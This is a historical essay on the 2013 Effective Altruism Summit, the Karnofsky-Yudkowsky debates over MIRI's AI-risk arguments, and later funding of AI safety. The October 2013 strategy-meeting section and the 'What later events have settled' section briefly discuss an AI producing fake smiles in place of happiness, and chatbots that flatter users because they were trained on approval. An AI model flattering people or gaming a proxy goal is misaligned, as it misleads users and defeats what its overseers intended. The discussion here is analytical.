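They agreed more on how to argue for the cause. Karnofsky was tired of people who told him to read "Astronomical Waste", an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the value lost if humanity never settles space, and then considered the matter closed. The essay does not address whether existential risk is neglected, meaning whether others already spend enough on it. Yudkowsky reread it over lunch and found no errors, but wished it had warned readers not to conclude that charities working explicitly on existential risk were the best choice. All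 three men also rejected "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else.

Karnofsky gave competing views of the world something closer to equal weight, so that the view with the largest made-up number did not automatically win. Yudkowsky objected with the example of a reverse lottery ticket, which pays its buyer $1 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million, an expected harm of $10. People who weighed each possibility only by its probability would keep buying the tickets, because the harm is so unlikely. Karnofsky answered that he would base a decision on large numbers when the estimates behind them were robust. This resolves the lottery example, where the odds are known, but doesn't settle how robust an estimate has to be. Yudkowsky didn't think his own case depended on small probabilities,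 since he put the chance of the AI scenario that worried him above 50%.

They also differed over the value of creating future lives. Karnofsky compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He wanted the dirt cleaned off, but was unsure how much better the painting would be if it were vastly larger. Yudkowsky believed that anyone who could see a flourishing intergalactic civilisation would recognise its value at once. Karnofsky ended by saying that he often heard such arguments and suspected they were wrong for reasons he could not yet think of.

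Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were closer on practical questions. Asked what he would change if he fully accepted Yudkowsky's ethical aim, Karnofsky said he would put somewhat more emphasis on AI and the far future. Both thought their whole disagreement might come down to how AI would develop. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) continued the discussion by email over the following months, and Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell had been somewhat "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the far future. He said this was because his state of mind was hard to convey.

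### The case against unproven causes

A month after the Summit, Peter Hurford, who now uses the surname Wildeford, made a similar case to donors in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*. Wildeford (2013) agreed that the far future matters most but denied that anyone could reliably influence it. He planned to go back to funding GiveWell's top charities, except where a donation would teach him something about impact.

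His best evidence was the record of estimates in global health, which can be checked. One published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43, almost 100 times higher. Estimates about AI, which nobody can check in this way, could be much further off. Long chains of reasoning make them even less reliable, because ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right have only a 35% chance of all being right.

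Wildeford also compared speculative causes to a $2 lottery ticket that he would not want to buy, with somewhere between a 1 in 150 and a 1 in 10 chance of winning $100. The example is weaker than it looks, because the ticket is worth between $0.67 and $10. If every chance in that range is equally likely, it is worth $5.33 on average, and somebody who cares only about expected value should buy it. Wildeford's real difficulty is that nobody could defend even a range of odds for AI.

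*Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* used MIRI's argument as one of three "very common appeals to commonsense". In the essay's discussion on LessWrong, one reader wished they lived on a planet where such appeals were common. MIRI's side later answered the complaint about feedback by arguing that mathematicians such as Turing, Shannon and Kolmogorov had laid the foundations of new fields, and that writing a proof is a quick way to find out whether an idea works. But a proof doesn't show whether the theorem applies to real AI, which was the more doubtful step.

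Wildeford soon decided his main point was the need to gather information under uncertainty, and he no longer thought it important to give to the Against Malaria Foundation himself. By October 2024 he was running IAPS, an AI policy think tank, and a reader had asked him when he changed his mind.

### The strategy meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky discussed his doubts about MIRI's technical plans more fully at a meeting on 27 October 2013. He called it because he and two friends at Stanford, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, often found MIRI's strategy baffling. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei was a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published a twelve-point summary of the disagreements in two columns. Steinhardt drafted it and Yudkowsky rewrote his own side, so the entries in one column are not always direct replies to those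 in the other.

| Subject | The critics | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics or logic | Steinhardt: statistical methods can be very robust, and logical ones are unlikely to reach human level | Friendly AI needs lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent goal; nice past behaviour is not enough |
| An AI that maximises smiling faces instead of happiness | Steinhardt, Amodei: an implausible kind of failure | It illustrates a worrying class of failures |
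| Learning goals | Steinhardt: learning from a limited family of goals is not very different from learning any goal | It is extremely hard to define a family that includes what humans value |
| Whether "Is Terri Schiavo a person?" picks out a natural category | Steinhardt, Karnofsky, Amodei: yes | No |
| When to tackle the hard problems | Karnofsky: later, with help from better tool AI | There may be no time left, and such helpers may not be safe |
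| An "oracle" that answers questions | Steinhardt, Amodei: relatively plausible | Really hard |
| AI's effect on later AI | Steinhardt: AI below human level will not have a huge impact on its successors | Building very powerful AI involves the AI optimising itself towards goals |
| Inspecting an oracle's internal state | Steinhardt, Amodei: not too hard | Often opaque at first, and only partly transparent later |
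| Self-criticism | Steinhardt, Karnofsky: novices' failings say nothing about academics | Novices do not ask what could go wrong with their ideas |
| What academics lack | Karnofsky: mainly a willingness to choose topics by importance | Many things go wrong at once, so almost nobody attempts the research |
| Rallying people behind safety | Karnofsky, Amodei: relatively easy | Hard |
| Giving problems to academics | Steinhardt, Amodei: a description in English is enough | MIRI must first make a problem precise, perhaps half solving it |

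Several of these points involve what Yudkowsky called a change of context. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, he said that he trusted a statistical guarantee as long as the next case came from the same barrel as the earlier ones. A much more capable AI would face cases from outside that barrel. For example, an AI might produce smiles by making people happy while it has no other means, then manufacture smiling faces once it can. Amodei objected that an AI clever enough to do this was unlikely to have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and manufactured smiles, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. An AI with a false belief can correct itself when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable happens when it has the wrong values.

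This also explains the question about Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Yudkowsky thought an AI would learn whatever concepts helped it predict the world, and that moral concepts like personhood would not be among them. Steinhardt expected an AI to learn them anyway, to predict people.

### What later events have settled

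Steinhardt was right about how people would build capable AI. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained statistically on huge amounts of data, and logical methods play a minor part. He was also largely right that such systems would pick up human concepts, since a language model can discuss the Schiavo case sensibly. This does not answer Yudkowsky's deeper worry, because a system can understand human values without acting on them.

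The critics were also closer to right about oracles. Yudkowsky guessed that an oracle with no goals would take 50 years longer to build than Friendly AI, yet chatbots that answer questions in plain English arrived within a decade. It is debatable whether these chatbots are free of goals. Companies have since given them the means to act, much as the systems administrator's habits suggested, so they soon stopped being tools in Karnofsky's sense.

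Yudkowsky was right that the inner workings of AI would be hard to interpret, and researchers still understand them only in part. Steinhardt's claim that weaker AI would have little effect on its successors has proved wrong, because developers now use AI to write code for the next generation. Later evidence partly supports Yudkowsky in the dispute over smiling faces. Chatbots trained on people's approval tend to flatter them, which is a mild case of an AI pursuing a sign of success instead of success itself.

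One of Yudkowsky's own forecasts failed. When Steinhardt said there were strong incentives to work out how an AI should learn what to value, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it and predicted that in 30 years the answer would still be nobody. Every leading AI company now employs people to work on this. Their methods remain imperfect, and the chance that a failure would permanently end humanity's prospects is as hard to estimate as it was in 2014.

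## How AI risk became a cause of effective altruism, and the Summit's part in it

In the week after the Summit, Luke Muehlhauser wrote a short essay called "Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism". He opened by saying it had been a pleasure to see all the movement's major strands in one place, so the essay came directly out of the week in Oakland. He put AI under "the far future", the cause of protecting people who may live in later centuries, rather than giving it its own heading.

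### Four focus areas

Muehlhauser ordered the areas roughly by how large and visible they seemed to him:

1. Poverty reduction, the area of GiveWell, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save.
2. "Meta" effective altruism, meaning work on the movement itself and on its members' abilities. He put 80,000 Hours, CFAR and Leverage here.
3. The far future, which included MIRI.
4. Animal suffering, where Effective Animal Activism was the only organisation he knew of.

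He supported the third heading with the argument that nearly all potential value lies in the future. He noted that Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano still thought nearer goals, such as reducing poverty, might do more for that future than direct efforts to improve it.

Muehlhauser ran MIRI, so he had a stake in how people classified the movement. He didn't exaggerate the size of his own area, which he ranked third. But the list still favored MIRI, because it put the institute's cause on the same level as global poverty.

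He left out a fifth heading for the environmental movement, though it was large, because he knew of few effective altruists who had compared the causes closely and chosen that one. The groups under his four headings had influenced each other and had all considered each other's causes. So he was describing a network of people, which included MIRI whether or not its argument about AI was correct.

Classifying AI risk as a far-future cause also tied it to the controversial premise that later centuries have overwhelming value. Someone who expects dangerous AI within their own lifetime doesn't need that premise to care about the risk, since the victims would include people alive today.

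Muehlhauser finished by asking effective altruists to "go out of their way" to work together, whichever causes they favoured.

The essay soon became introductory reading. *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (Carey, 2015) reprinted it as chapter 17, two chapters after an essay on preventing human extinction by Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage. Muehlhauser also wrote a chapter about MIRI, one of seven organisations with a chapter each.

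A newcomer who read only the introduction would have formed a different idea of the movement. In it, Singer and William MacAskill list some of the world's problems: extreme poverty, ill-health, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and the risk of war. They don't mention AI. The achievements they cite are mostly pledges, bed nets, deworming treatments and cash transfers, and they recommend a regular donation to a GiveWell charity as the easiest way to start. They mention the argument that existential risk might be the most important cause only in their summary of the later chapters.

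### The 2014 Summit and Effective Altruism Global

Leverage split the 2014 meeting into two parts. A Retreat from 27 July to 1 August kept the intimate style of 2013, and a larger conference on 2 and 3 August took the name "Summit". In *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, Ben Landau-Taylor told LessWrong readers that rationality and existential risk reduction were part of the movement "more than ever". He was advertising to people who cared about both, so his statement is weak evidence that the movement had changed.

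MIRI had a substantial part in 2014. MIRI (2014) listed four talks across the two events. Muehlhauser introduced the institute and spoke on steering the future of AI. Yudkowsky gave one talk on caring about many distant people in strange situations and another on what MIRI was doing and why. They also took part in a panel and held office hours. It is impossible to say how much of this was new, because so little is known about what MIRI did at the first Summit.

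In the comments under Landau-Taylor's announcement, one reader linked to more videos from "last year's" Summit and recommended Karnofsky's keynote to beginners. Another said they had learned a lot from it despite having followed GiveWell closely since 2009. At least one of the 2013 talks was therefore probably online for people who had not attended, but it was about GiveWell.

In 2015 the series became Effective Altruism Global, with conferences in San Francisco, Oxford and Melbourne. *EA Global Videos* (2015), an index of that year's recordings, includes a talk by Nick Bostrom called "Astronomical Stakes". Bostrom also sat on a panel about superintelligence with Elon Musk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares. Global poverty and animal advocacy each had a session with three speakers.

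Jacy Reese Anthis, who spoke in the animal session, recalls that he "ruffled a lot of feathers" to get the subject on the agenda. His *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022) also cites Muehlhauser's four areas as an acknowledgement of animal advocacy, but misdates the essay to 2014. In two years, one of the two smallest areas on Muehlhauser's list had gained a panel with Musk, while supporters of the other, animal advocacy, were still arguing for a place.

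### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

A conference programme doesn't reliably show where a movement's money goes. Funding for AI work depended heavily on Karnofsky, who advised donors against MIRI in 2012 but later advocated funding work on AI risk. He explained his reasons in a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and in a much longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

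According to the longer account, Karnofsky wrote his 2012 critique believing that any important topic would have recognised experts. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, so he inferred that the experts had strong objections they were not bothering to state. His distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those objections were.

After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. His team started a brief investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that people were neglecting the problem without good reason.

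The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of highly capable AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. But it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico then convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise.

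Most of this evidence is about what researchers thought, so it removes a reason to doubt MIRI but doesn't show that MIRI was right. Karnofsky also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made it look easier to build a capable agent than a capable tool. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect. He had thought both outcomes unlikely.

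Karnofsky does not mention the Effective Altruism Summit in the long account, although he does mention other meetings. He says he attended the Singularity Summit in 2011, and he gives the Puerto Rico conference a lot of credit.

The one indirect connection is that the week in Oakland may have helped to bring about Karnofsky's January 2014 conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, since Yudkowsky said in the transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues that he knew Karnofsky's views mostly from the Summit. Karnofsky came to think better of MIRI's staff partly because they did not rely on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and he links to that conversation as something that changed his mind on this. But he had been discussing MIRI's ideas with its supporters since 2007 and by then worked across the bay from its office, so the conversation would probably have happened anyway.

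### Grants for AI safety

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because of Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy named AI a priority in March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). That August it made a grant to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* puts the grant at $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

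MIRI waited another year for its first grant from Good Ventures, which was for $500,000 and was followed by larger ones. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes the first grant as made "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | For research proposals, alongside a $10 million programme funded by Musk |
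| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | General support over two years |
| April 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | General support over two years |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains the 2017 increase. Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge the quality of MIRI's work and had worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. Then a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation gave a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. On balance, the views of its technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It increased the grant because it now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the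 research would turn out to be extremely valuable, which would not have been enough to meet GiveWell's standard of proven charities.

The four grants for general support total about $14.6 million. The last one, together with money still due from 2019, covered roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for the next two years. MIRI's fundraising target in the summer of 2013 was $200,000.

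### Where the organisations stand now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is about 11 times the total of those four MIRI grants.

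The funder says it is hurrying because AI might transform the world within the next few years. "The far future" is therefore a less natural heading for AI than it was in 2013. Muehlhauser, who chose that heading, now works at Coefficient Giving and helps recommend its grants.

The work MIRI presented to effective altruists in 2013 was technical research, which remained its main focus until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). It then turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, and MIRI has drafted an international agreement to address the danger. It still supports a small amount of technical research.

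MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It later reported that its fundraiser that December raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. The matching funds came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, one of the Summit's keynote speakers, makes grants. MIRI says it started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, in 2026.

In 2013, Muehlhauser had doubts about whether Friendly AI research was the best approach. The movement's largest funder came to agree that AI mattered but spent most of its money on other approaches. MIRI eventually turned to another approach as well.

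AI has become one of the largest causes without driving out the older ones, and money for global health has kept growing. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI safety received roughly a third of its giving.

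### Was there a turn to the far future?

In 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism, the current name for the far future cause. Many journalists and academics concluded that a movement focused on bed nets had recently changed direction.

Readers of *When Did EA Start?* argued over this in the comments. One thought the story was mostly wrong, because poverty, animals, the far future and work on the movement itself had all been major themes at the 2013 Summit and probably for several years before it. Another agreed that MacAskill was a longtermist by 2012 but did not think he had mentioned it in *Doing Good Better*, his popular introduction to the movement. A third said that nobody denied these concerns were there from the start, but that critics worried longtermism had gone from being roughly equal with the other causes to dominating both funding and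 the material for newcomers.

The Summit is good evidence for the first commenter's claim. Tallinn, Omohundro and MIRI all spoke there, which could not have happened if the movement had turned to AI risk only later. The Summit does not refute the third commenter's claim, because a cause can have speakers at a conference and still be small. Muehlhauser ranked the far future third that same month, and Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was still tiny in 2015 compared with today. The movement changed a great deal after 2013, but it did so by expanding a cause it already had.

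A more serious accusation is that the movement's leaders hid their real priorities. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman argues that they talked about global poverty to the public and new recruits, while the core of the movement pursued AI safety and existential risk. Phrases such as "doing good" could cover both. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years observing the movement's online spaces and analysed 4,836 documents, including 1,197 from three forums.

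Her best evidence concerns the people at Oxford. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo. Beckstead wrote about existential risk in 2010 and 2011 while presenting himself to the press as a campaigner against poverty. In 2012 MacAskill observed that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animals and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation".

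This shows that several founders cared about existential risk from the beginning and emphasised poverty in public. It is harder to show that they did so to lead recruits from one cause to the other. Gleiberman chose not to interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than they were online. That is reasonable, but it means she has to infer their motives from what they wrote. MacAskill's remark fits her theory, but it also fits the simpler one that people changed their minds after hearing an argument. She accepts that effective altruists sincerely believe in the causes they promote.

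Her account fits GiveWell less well, though she counts it as one of the movement's two founding organisations. Karnofsky, who later directed the movement's largest source of money, publicly criticised MIRI in 2012 and described in detail how he changed his mind. He would not have needed three years of persuasion if AI safety had been the whole movement's settled agenda from the start. The 2015 handbook also counts against a strict version of her claim, since it gave MIRI a chapter. But its introduction mentions bed nets and leaves AI out of its list of problems, which is what we would expect if she were right.

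### The overlap before 2013

If the causes had already come together by 2013, the Summit did not first unite them. Anthis describes effective altruism as at least four overlapping communities that met between 2008 and 2012. The earliest was MIRI, with the LessWrong forum. The others were GiveWell with Good Ventures, a utilitarian forum called Felicifia, and the Oxford groups around Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

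Anthis took part in these events and helped to start THINK, so he may somewhat favor the circles he knew best, but other evidence supports his account. Karnofsky met supporters of MIRI in 2007. By early 2009 Anna Salamon was explaining GiveWell to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, and in December 2010 the forum held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Holly Morgan, Rob Wiblin, Ord and MacAskill all used Felicifia. The network that Morgan and Wiblin joined in Oakland had existed online for years.

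Anthis thinks the four communities came fully together around the name "effective altruism" with Singer's February 2013 TED talk. That is probably too simple, since a talk can popularise a name without getting organisations to cooperate. A week in one house was better suited to encouraging cooperation, and Muehlhauser wrote that he saw people from different strands learning from each other. But nobody has pointed to a joint project or grant that began there, and Karnofsky's reasons for funding AI safety all have other origins. The Summit's clearest contribution to the cause is Muehlhauser's list, which gave effective altruists a simple description of themselves that included AI risk.

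### Leverage after 2013

Leverage gradually lost its place in the movement. Anthis recalls that THINK faded within a couple of years as student groups became more independent. In 2015 Leverage still gave an update at Effective Altruism Global, where Geoff Anders also spoke on prioritisation research. But Gleiberman notes that the Centre for Effective Altruism now organises the conferences and selects the guests. The Centre's main figures had apparently stayed away from the first Summit.

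By 2019 some effective altruists wanted no association with Leverage. That year, a news story about a former employee's far-right contacts prompted an online discussion. One critic wrote that most of the committed effective altruists they knew found Leverage "pretty sketchy" and disliked its efforts to associate itself with the movement. The critic later withdrew a sweeping claim about other staff and apologised. Another participant accused Leverage of removing its early documents from web archives. If it did, that might help explain why so little of its own material about the Summit survives. Others welcomed Leverage's plans to be more open.

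The Summit still has defenders besides Anders and Salamon. In 2023 John Maxwell commented under *When Did EA Start?* that the early Summits were "pretty important". Someone replied that the first one came too late to have started the movement, though it may have mattered for its growth. Neither Maxwell nor the person who replied mentioned Leverage's reputation.

Singer and MacAskill left the Summit out of the short history in their handbook introduction in April 2015, when Leverage was still welcome at the movement's main conference. Anthis does not mention the Summit either, although he openly credits Mark Lee of Leverage with helping to start THINK. Embarrassment about Leverage therefore does not explain very well why effective altruists play down the Summit. All three writers may have thought that the movement was already under way by the time its members met in Oakland.
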